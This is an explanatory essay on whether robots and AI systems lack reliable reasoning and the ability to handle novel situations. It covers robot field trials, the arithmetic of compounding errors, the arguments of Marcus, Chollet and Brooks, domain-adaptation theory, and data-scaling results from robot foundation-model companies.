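# Do machines lack reliable reasoning and the ability to handle novel situations, and will the gap last?

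## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many people think that robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot yet reason reliably or adapt to changing circumstances, and so should not be trusted with much responsibility. Many robot builders agree. NDTV reported that at the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026, one supplier said most of the humanoids the public sees are either remotely controlled by a person or follow very specific paths and chores. Another complained that the AI models behind the newer machines do not always behave the same way twice. A robot that can do a task once is much easier to make than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

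A trial in a shop gives the claim some support. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot ran six of its G2 humanoids for 24 hours in an operating convenience store in Shanghai. They completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 retrievals or deliveries of goods and 147 coffees, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). Participants deliberately made the work harder by asking the robots to tell sugary from sugar-free Coke, putting obstacles in their way, and shaking a container while a robot was trying to pick up food. Four of the six robots passed the assessment. The shelf-patrol robot failed because it could not keep up with the shop's turnover. The cleaning robot came upon a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ran out of the shop.

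### Reliability and novelty

The shelf robot fell short at its ordinary work, while the cleaning robot apparently managed its rounds until something in the scene changed. Citing both as proof that robots "aren't ready" obscures that the two failures would need different repairs and that different tests would have caught them.

The claim therefore has two parts. The first concerns reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated attempts at tasks it is able to do. The second concerns novelty, which is any difference between the situation a system faces and those in its training, from a moved object to an event nobody foresaw. The gap is how far a machine falls short of a competent human in reliability, in handling novelty, or in both.

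A machine can be reliable without being able to handle novel situations, and vice versa. A factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times is extremely reliable but cannot cope with a different car. By contrast, the Californian company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids, running a model named Helix 2.5, had finished 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that the figures are the company's own and have had no independent peer review. If they hold up, the robots coped with a good deal of novelty but failed to finish nearly half the trials.

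The same distinction applies to the word "think". A language model that solves a familiar type of puzzle nine times in ten has a reliability problem. If it solves every puzzle of that type but fails when the wording or the rules change, it has trouble with novelty.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a machine failed because a situation was new to it or because it handles familiar situations unreliably. Without AgiBot's training data, for example, nobody can say whether a full bin was new to the cleaning robot or familiar but handled badly that night.

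### A ladder of novelty

The word "novel" is too broad to be useful. The table below divides novelty into levels, using the example of a robot that has learned to put a carrot on a plate in one kitchen.

| Rung | What the robot meets |
|---|---|
| Moved object | The carrot lies at the far edge of the counter |
| New object | A courgette lies where the carrot used to be |
| New room | The carrot and the plate are in a neighbour's kitchen |
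| New task | The owner asks the robot to peel the carrot |
| New body | The owner copies the learned program to a robot with a longer arm and a different gripper |
| Unforeseen event | A toddler pulls the plate away as the arm comes down |

Generalisation means success on cases that were not in the training data. Roboticists often call it transfer when a robot uses a learned skill with new objects, in new places, on new tasks or in a new body.

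The rungs run only roughly from easy to hard, because a change that looks big to a person may be small for the machine, and the other way round. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes more exactly, by whether they alter the first camera images (a visual change), the instruction (a semantic change) or the movements that an expert would have to make (a behavioural change). A single change can do more than one of these, which gives seven possible combinations, and the paper divides these into 22 narrower types. Repainting the sink, for example, alters the images but not the required movements, while filling an opaque jug with water means the arm needs a different grip even though the images stay the same.

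Success on one rung therefore does not establish success on the next. Gao and colleagues tested three openly available robot models on four basic tasks and 55 altered versions of them, running each model five times on each, for 885 trials in all. They then checked whether models that did well on one type of change also did well on others. Among purely visual changes, the average correlation was 0.84, so a model that did better than the others on one type tended to do better on the rest. Between groups of changes, the correlation was 0.02, so a model's ranking on one group did not help predict its ranking on another. Even within the semantic group it was −0.07, and models that coped better with rephrased instructions were not generally better at understanding references to an object's colour. The calculation uses only a handful of models, so the exact values deserve little weight. But these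 results give no grounds for inferring that a model that can handle a moved carrot can also handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) don't assume that a robot's skill carries over to new conditions unless somebody has shown that it does. For example, one robot that unlocked a door turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its makers had trained it on the particular locks used. They also warn against assuming that a robot that copes with a large change will cope with a smaller one. A robot that can wipe counters in an unfamiliar home may still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full rather than nearly empty.

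The top rung, handling unforeseen events, is harder to test than the others. Testers can buy a courgette or rent a second kitchen, but they can't list an unforeseen event as a test condition, because they would have to foresee it first. They can only try a sample of surprises they devise themselves, as the participants in the Shanghai shop did, and then watch what happens over long periods of use.

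### How a robot learns a task

The robots in dispute mostly run on a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements and is learned from examples rather than written by hand. To produce the examples, a person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) and takes it through the task hundreds of times, as the designer of a set of household robot challenges explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The recordings contain the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the movements the person commanded, along with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate".

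Training does not start from a blank network. Engineers take a vision-language model, which has already learned from a great mass of images and text and so already connects the word "carrot" with the look of one, and train it further until it puts out robot movements. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the usual recipe in their paper on a robot foundation model of that name, meaning a model pretrained on broad data for many tasks or robots. The network receives recent images, joint positions and the instruction, and has to predict the short run of movements that the demonstrator made next (an "action chunk"). Training adjusts the network so as to maximise, on average over all the recordings, the quantity

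log π(movements | observations, instruction)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a movement. In words: make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot's sensors registered at the time. In use the robot often carries out only the first part of the predicted chunk before the network takes in fresh images and predicts again.

A smaller network attached to the first, the "action expert", often produces the movements. It typically starts from random numbers and refines them into a trajectory, so different starting numbers can produce different paths. This helps when some demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and others on the right, because a network that averaged the two would drive the arm into the cup. But it also means that the same scene can lead to different movements on different occasions, which is part of what the engineers in Boston were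 complaining about.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task, usually comes last. According to Rivière and Denain, the best results on the harder tasks still depend on it. It doesn't always take much data. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, reported collecting under nine hours of task-specific data for most of a set of challenge tasks that included the door key.

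For longer chores, many developers add a planner above the policy to break "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Language models can fill this kind of supervising role, but Anthropic found that a VLA still performed somewhat worse with a language model supervising it than it did alone. The strongest models did help on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

Robots often learn walking, dancing and acrobatics another way, by practising in simulation, where a computer can run countless repetitions in seconds. Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the result a "blind gymnast" because it performs its routine superbly until an unexpected kerb or small child interrupts it.

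In the basic method, developers train the policy to imitate recorded demonstrations. The training score measures how closely it matches them, not whether the carrot reaches the plate, and it cannot show what the policy would do in a situation missing from the recordings. Some developers add later training stages that do score outcomes. Even then, a good training score doesn't settle either half of the claim, so someone has to run the robot and count how often it succeeds.

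Most robots now at work have not learned their tasks. Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics count reported by Market Business News, and Rivière and Denain note that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines. A scripted arm repeats a fixed sequence of positions. It is reliable because engineers have arranged the line so that the part arrives in the same place, at the same angle, every time. So it is false that robots in general are unreliable, but the scripted arm's reliability is not evidence about a machine that has to find the carrot first. Warehouse picking robots are an intermediate case. They handle thousands of kinds of object, with over 99% reliability by roboticists' estimates, but in buildings that suit them.

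### Two pieces of arithmetic

Most household chores are sequences of steps, and small failure rates compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the chore, then a chore of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete a fifty-step chore 60.5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the chore 95.1% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the robot could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

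A household chore can take more than fifty steps. The Decoder reports that Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. At 99% reliability per action, a robot would complete that sequence about 54% of the time. By the same formula, the 56% result from the unfamiliar homes would mean that the robots got nearly 99% of individual steps right, if those chores took fifty steps each (an assumption made only for this calculation).

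Assuming that one failed step ruins the whole chore is harsh. If the robot can detect a failure and try once more, with the same 99% chance, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the fifty-step chore succeeds 99.5% of the time instead of 60.5%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore help more than cutting each step's failure rate tenfold. Retries help less in practice, because whatever made the gripper slip on a wet glass the first time will probably make it slip again, and the robot can't retry the step if the glass has broken.

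The second calculation shows how much a run of successes proves. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f) to the power n, which drops to 5% when f is roughly 3/n. This is the basis of the statisticians' rule of three: after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Three hundred flawless trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 flawless trials, which for a four-minute chore is 200 hours of robot time, excluding resets. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that real hardware is expensive and that somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt, so most research tests use far fewer trials. With five trials per condition, as in the tests by Gao and colleagues, a perfect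 score is still compatible with a failure rate of about 45% (calculated exactly, because the rule of three is too crude for so few trials). Such tests can compare broad groups of conditions, but they include too few trials to show that a robot is reliable in any one condition.

A demonstration video is weaker evidence still. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid what the robot cannot do. Even the 1,730 tasks completed in Shanghai do not give us a failure rate, because TechSpot does not report how many attempts failed and could not establish whether people had helped.

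The rule of three also covers only the conditions of the trials, which connects reliability to the handling of novel situations. Putting a carrot on a plate three hundred times without failure in one kitchen gives a bound on the failure rate in that kitchen, but a bound for another kitchen requires new trials there.

### The comparison with people

Intuition is a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they are intricate. Abstract reasoning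 evolved recently, and he thought it seems harder than it is.

Moravec's observation was a fair description of its time, but it is unreliable as a general law. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has tested it empirically, that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems will turn out to be easy. Recent surprises support the last point. The designer who spoke to Scientific American had expected that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots with cameras and simple grippers did both after enough demonstrations, and he admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" them. Moravec's point is still useful as a caution that a machine's score on a reasoning test is little evidence of its physical dexterity, and vice versa.

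A fair comparison also requires measuring how well people do. People drop glasses and misread labels, and a new shop assistant needs to be shown round before the first shift. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts is worse than a person only if the person fails less often at the same job, after a comparable chance to learn it, and many robot studies never measure the person. Gao and colleagues, for instance, compare robot models with one another. Ai and colleagues did test people, but they were expert operators teleoperating the robot on their first attempts at the task. That is a sensible way to judge the policy, since it and the operators use the same robot arms, but it doesn't show whether the robot folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

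Errors compound over many steps for people too. Someone who got 99% of steps right and never noticed a mistake would finish a fifty-step chore only 60.5% of the time. A competent cook who drops a carrot picks it up, rinses it and continues, and a fair test has to give the robot the same chance to correct its mistakes.

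## The view that learning from examples cannot handle real novelty

Some researchers think the gap comes from the way these machines learn, so more of the same training would not remove it. They accept that a machine can learn a great many tasks if people demonstrate them often enough, but they doubt that it can handle situations the demonstrations did not include.

### Marcus on the edge of the training data

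The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well enough within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he traces the point back to his early tests of small networks, which failed at simple arithmetic and sentence prediction on examples outside the training range. In a 1999 experiment, he found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

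In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus attributes this failure to the "localism" of training. For example, a network might learn to copy binary numbers from a set containing only even ones. Every example ends in 0, so training never adjusts the connections behind the last digit to produce a 1. Given 111, the network may well return 110. A child would copy the last digit correctly because she applies one rule to every digit, whereas training adjusts each of the network's outputs separately.

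His main evidence in 2025 was a study by Apple researchers. They tested reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering, on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help.

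Marcus concedes that many people fail at eight discs too. The puzzle is also an odd test of novelty, since its solutions are widely available online. Eight discs take 255 moves and seven take 127, so small errors adding up could explain some of the drop, but not all of it. If independent errors cut success to 80% over 127 moves, they would cut it to about 64% over 255, which is far from zero. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, report a milder version of the problem. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their results still fluctuated strongly between versions of simple problems with the same structure and difficulty.

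Marcus has not changed his mind. In 2026 he praised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because leaked source code showed that it was not a pure neural network. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a 3,167-line component at its centre, made up largely of hand-written if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus calls this a vindication of "neurosymbolic" AI, the combination of networks with explicit rules that he has advocated for 25 years. But the leak doesn't show how much the rules contribute, and he cites no comparison of the agent with and without them. He thinks that neural networks on their own cannot handle novelty, not that no machine can, and even in 2025 he wrote that deep learning was not dead.

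Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, does not think language models will lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and handling things. He proposes a different kind of learning, in which networks learn to predict how a physical scene will develop.

### Chollet on skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score on that task is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle a different one.

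Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the tasks depart from that practice (the generalisation difficulty). Suppose two robots with the same built-in knowledge both fold shirts correctly 95% of the time, but one needed 10,000 demonstrations and the other 20. By this definition, the robot that needed 20 is more intelligent, and it is also more likely to cope with an unfamiliar item such as a fitted sheet.

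Skill is easy to confuse with intelligence because, in people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities, and Chollet argues that its play shows the intelligence of its programmers rather than its own.

He also describes levels of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar cat. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain, including situations the developers did not foresee, and his examples include a domestic robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 he thought that only living things had achieved it, and that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level. Figure's reported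 56% in unfamiliar homes would be a step towards the broad level, if the number is accurate.

Critics doubt that the definition captures all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's own test, ARC, which consists of abstract visual puzzles, may end up measuring aptitude for such puzzles. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) uses a similar measure of efficiency and points out that a deployed system that no longer learns scores zero on it, which does not mean the system has no intelligence.

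Chollet accepts that how a machine acquired its skills may not matter if it only has to do a task specified in advance. He considers task performance a perfectly good measure in that case, but inadequate for machines that have to deal with situations nobody planned for, as in domestic robotics.

### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies had drawn the wrong lesson from the success of machine learning in speech, images and text. Brooks has long experience, having built humanoid robots since 1992, but also a commercial interest, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

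In all three fields, he says, engineers prepared the data to suit the problem before learning began. Speech systems typically cut the sound into frames of around 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. Image networks preserve the layout of the pixels and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words. Much of this preparation grew out of older technologies for recording and sending speech, images and writing. Nobody has developed an equivalent technology for touch.

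People depend on touch to handle objects. Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Figure and Tesla had announced plans to teach their robots from video of people at work, which doesn't record what their hands feel. Brooks calls this collecting the wrong data.

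Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. They learn a policy, which reacts to what the sensors register at each moment, but he suspects that people often follow a plan for the whole manipulation and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Later results count against part of this argument. Brooks cited his colleague Benjie Holson's household challenges to show how far robots had to go, but robots have since completed two of them, the key and the peanut butter, without sensing force. The match videos are also mixed evidence. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, though she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. Touch may matter more for speed, and for handling objects the hand hides from view, than for whether a robot can do a task at all.

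In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that his further argument, that learning might not be the right approach, "may not hold up". He remains confident that his other two objections, that robots learn from the wrong data and learn the wrong thing, will hold for at least the next ten years. Neither objection rules out a robot that learns from touch, and Brooks points to a group at MIT whose device lets a person wear a robot hand alongside their own and record what its touch sensors register.

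### What theory guarantees in a new setting

Marcus's complaint has a counterpart in learning theory. The standard guarantees assume that training cases and later cases come from the same distribution, as if drawn at random from one pool. With enough examples, the error measured in training is then close to the true error. The guarantees no longer apply after a distribution shift, which is a change in the range of cases.

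Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still say. Their theorem covers rules that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a particular grip will hold a carrot. Suppose a robot has learned such a rule, h, in one kitchen (the source, S) and now has to use it in a neighbour's (the target, T). Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

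- ε_T(h) is the rule's error in the new kitchen, as a share of all cases there.
- ε_S(h) is its error in the old kitchen.
- d(S, T) measures how different the kitchens are for the kind of rule the robot can learn. Take any two such rules and find how often they disagree in each kitchen. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d.
- λ is the lowest total error, adding both kitchens together, that any single rule of this kind could achieve.

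When developers estimate d from a limited number of images, the theorem includes an allowance for sampling error. This allowance shrinks as they collect more images, which don't need labels.

Suppose the rule is wrong 2% of the time in the old kitchen, the largest difference in disagreement is 30 percentage points, and λ is 3%. The error in the new kitchen is then at most 35%, but it could still be 2%. If the largest difference were 95 points, the limit would be 100%, which is true of any rule. In either case the rule could fail in the new kitchen, but the upper bound doesn't imply that it will.

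The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the neighbour's sink is bright red, a rule based on colour can tell the two kitchens apart every time, so d may be large even though the sink's colour has no effect on the carrot. A network that ignored the sink's colour would represent the kitchens as more alike. In the earlier paper *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues identified a good representation of the input as a crucial factor in adapting to a new setting. That is one reason to start a robot's training from a model already trained on many kitchens.

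The theorem comes closest to the structural view when λ is large. For example, a plain left-hand drawer might hold cutlery in the old kitchen, while an identical drawer in the new one holds tea towels. No rule based on the drawer's appearance can be right in both kitchens, however much training takes place in the old one. A person could not guess correctly either, but would open the drawer and look.

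A few labelled examples from the new kitchen help. Suppose training weights errors in the new kitchen by α and errors in the old one by 1 − α. Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the error in the new kitchen by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). With the numbers above, the difference can reach 33 points when all the weight is on the old kitchen, and 16.5 points when the weights are equal. Putting all the weight on the new kitchen removes the difference, but an estimate from a handful of examples is noisy, so the best weight often lies in between. In their experiments on judging the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights beat using only old data, using only new data and counting every example equally.

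### How small slips compound

A robot can encounter situations outside its training data even in a familiar kitchen. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a policy that imitates an expert affects its own future inputs, because its movements determine what its cameras show next. Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre short of a carrot, where the person who recorded the demonstrations never stopped. The policy has no example of what to do there, so its next movement may well be worse and take the robot further from anything in the recordings.

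Let ε now stand for the chance of a slip at each step of a chore with T steps. In the worst case, the robot does everything wrong after its first slip. A slip at the first step then spoils T steps, a slip at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, which gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This grows roughly with the square of the chore's length. The table shows the exact expected number of wrong steps when ε is 0.1%. The figures for a robot that never recovers are slightly lower than the formula gives, because the formula counts some spoiled steps twice.

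| Steps in the chore | Robot never recovers | Robot recovers at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

The chance of slipping at least once in fifty steps is just under 5% in both columns. The columns differ in how many wrong steps a slip results in, which averages about 26 for the robot that cannot recover.

The remedy is to train the robot on its own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proposed training in several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learned policy, and tested the idea on a kart-racing game and Mario Bros. A later method, DAgger, asks an expert for the right action in the states the learner actually reaches, so the training data includes cases like the gripper that stopped short. Plain imitation can produce a total error of order T²ε, according to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). Corrections can reduce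 this to order Tε, so doubling the length of a chore doubles the total error instead of quadrupling it.

This improvement requires an expert who can say what the robot should have done, a policy that can learn the right response in those messier states as well as in the tidy demonstrations, and mistakes that can be repaired. Once the robot has knocked a glass off the counter, even an expert has no good next move. Expert time is also expensive, which helps explain why plain imitation remains common. The quadratic figure is a worst case, and theorists are still examining how much of the advantage of corrections is fundamental.

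Practice in simulation offers a similar benefit without an expert, because the robot learns from the situations that its own mistakes create. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says most modern humanoids walk using learned controllers. At RoboCup, an international robot football competition, humanoids fall less than they used to, and teams can run them without people following them. Biswas partly credits better hardware. He also says it is "absolutely not the case" that functioning humanoids already exist.

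### A permanent gap or a lack of coverage?

None of this shows that the gap is permanent. Both theorems give an upper bound on error, but proving permanence would require a lower bound, a failure rate that no amount of training could get below. The infants in Marcus's experiment are evidence that a learner with limited experience can extrapolate, which suggests that any limit comes from a particular way of learning. Chollet himself described the history of AI as slow progress from narrow towards broader generalisation.

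The theorems do support the weaker claim that coverage matters, and coverage is hard to achieve when there are many kinds of surprise and each is rare. Suppose a household can produce 1,000 kinds, each occurring independently in one chore in 10,000. After training on 3,000 chores, a robot would have encountered only about 260 of them, and about 7% of new chores would contain one it had never seen. After 30,000 chores, that would fall to about 0.5%. This assumes that one example is enough to learn from and that the list of surprises is finite. If new kinds keep appearing, as they do when people buy new gadgets or have children, some will always be missing from the training data.

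More examples of the same type may also lack information that a task requires. A million more hours of video, for instance, would still contain no record of touch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that the shifts from training conditions that today's large pretrained models face, such as gaps in knowledge and open-ended variation in tasks, differ in kind from those that earlier research considered. For a remedy they look to agents, systems that can take actions of their own, such as opening a drawer to see what is inside.

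The structural view can also be made to fit any result, because after a failure its supporters can always say that the situation was outside the training distribution. A contributor to *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks what remains outside once the distribution includes everything that anyone has written and every abstract recombination of it. To make the claim testable, supporters would have to say before the trial what counts as outside. That is easier for a robot trained on a known set of recordings than for a model trained on much of the internet. Testers could search the recordings for a plate that moves as the robot approaches it, predict failure if they find none, and then pull the plate away in a trial.

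## The view that more data and experience will close the gap

Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence think the gap exists because robots have too few examples and too little experience, not because they need a different kind of mind. Generalist, a company that former Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics researchers founded in 2024, agrees. On this view, a robot that fumbles when someone moves a plate may fail only because its training data contained too few moving plates.

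Their main precedent is the progress of language models. Generalist compares its robot models with OpenAI's early language models. GPT-2 could attempt many tasks but was hard to turn into a useful product, while GPT-3, a scaled-up successor, was good enough to write advertising copy. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg blame the slow progress of robotics on a lack of intelligence rather than on poor hardware. They expect varied data and larger models to provide that intelligence, as happened with language and vision. Hausman says he finds it "mind blowing" that one general-purpose learning method works for robots, images, language and sound.

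Critics like Marcus would reply that a network trained on more examples still fails on cases unlike them. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine answers this objection, telling the podcaster Patel that a network with varied enough training starts to recombine what it has learned. Solving a new task by combining skills learned separately is called compositional generalisation. For example, a language model can write a whole recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, even though dictionaries use it to show how single words sound.

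Levine has seen hints of the same thing in robots. One of his company's laundry robots picked up two T-shirts by accident, started folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. The team then dropped other things on the table, and the robot cleared them away every time. Another robot stood a shopping bag upright after it tipped over. Nobody had deliberately recorded that behaviour, but Levine concedes that somebody probably picked up a bag during data collection. Because anecdotes like these can't show whether a robot is recombining what it learned or repeating it from memory, the case for the data view depends more on controlled comparisons.

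### Does training in more homes help in a new one?

Earlier studies suggested that simple skills, such as picking up objects or opening drawers, carry over to new places if developers collect demonstrations in enough different places. The tasks usually took less than a minute, and success rates were often low. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), including Finn, Hausman and Levine, tried longer chores with two-armed robots on wheels.

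The team trained versions of its model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. The team used the same number of distinct examples for each version, so a difference between them would reflect the variety of places rather than the amount of data. The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes they had not seen. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model whose training included data from the test homes.

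On these chores, then, being in an unfamiliar home no longer lowered the robot's scores much. That is progress on handling novelty, and it took training data from about a hundred homes rather than millions. The results are weaker evidence of reliability. The scores count partial progress, so a robot that gets half the dishes into the sink earns about 50%, and the control model shows only what this kind of robot can do in a home it knows. The chores were also similar to those in the training data. Black and colleagues also tested the full model in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and found performance much like that in the mock homes.

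The result also depended on data from outside those homes. The wheeled robots contributed only about 400 hours of recordings. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including fixed robot arms, laboratory robots and captioned images from the web. Models that learned only from the wheeled robots did significantly worse, even when their data came from the test homes. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to how well the robot did the chores, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking out a named object of an unfamiliar kind.

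These researchers are betting that knowledge from one source can fill gaps in another, rather than relying only on more recordings of robots. Black and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover every plausible situation in a long chore with such recordings. A robot that has never handled a colander, for instance, may recognise one from captioned photographs and grip it as it would grip a bowl.

### Does broad training help with a new task?

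Toyota Research Institute tested pretraining more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which combined public data with demonstrations of more than 500 of its own tasks. The team then fine-tuned these policies on single tasks and compared them with specialist policies trained from scratch on the same tasks.

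The comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots and many thousands in simulation. On the real robots, each policy usually had 50 attempts at a task under each set of conditions. The testers did not know which policy was controlling the robot, the order was random, and an image overlaid on the camera view helped them return objects to the same starting positions. Few robot studies are this careful. Without these precautions, a tester who expects one policy to win can easily favor it, for example by placing a cup in a slightly better position.

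The pretrained policies did better overall, and their advantage grew when conditions changed. Among 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, they clearly beat the specialists on 3 under ordinary conditions and on 10 when the team altered them. Even with pretraining, the changes lowered success on most tasks.

Pretraining also helped with tasks that were not in the pretraining data. On five complex tasks in simulation, the pretrained policy matched a specialist with less than 30% of the task-specific data. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, it used 15% of the data and outperformed the specialist, which never finished the task. In another simulated experiment, when demonstrations of the new task were scarce, every increase in the amount and variety of pretraining data measurably improved performance.

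These are gains in learning speed more than in dependability. Success rates on the complex tasks were low, so the team judged performance largely by how many steps the robot completed. It also made the tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates around 50%, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how robots would do at ordinary work. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was no better overall than the specialists, and on real robots under ordinary conditions it was worse, though a data-processing error that the team discovered later may have contributed. Fine-tuning could also go wrong. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

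Generalist reports much higher success rates, but on simpler tasks. In April 2026 it announced GEN-1, a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wear while they work, with no robot movements in the data. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task. The figures below come from the company.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
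|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist does not say how many trials each percentage is based on, but it does report runs of 200 boxes, 100 phones and, on another task, more than 1,800 packed blocks without human intervention. If the company did not choose its best runs, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.5% for boxes, 3% for phones and about 0.17% for blocks. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need more than 99%.

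Both companies can cite evidence that new tasks now require less practice, and GEN-1.5, a later Generalist model, attempts some simple tasks after a single demonstration. This looks like progress by Chollet's measure of intelligence, but that measure also counts earlier experience, which was extensive at half a million hours.

### How quickly do errors fall as data grows?

The data view would be more useful if it could say how much data a given improvement needs. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) offers a formula. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, trained them further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far their predicted movements were from those a person had made. The error followed a power law:

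L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for a particular set of tasks. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as data increases. In a power law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. Doubling the data from 1,000 hours to 2,000 therefore reduces the error by the same proportion as doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000, but the second doubling requires a hundred times as much additional data.

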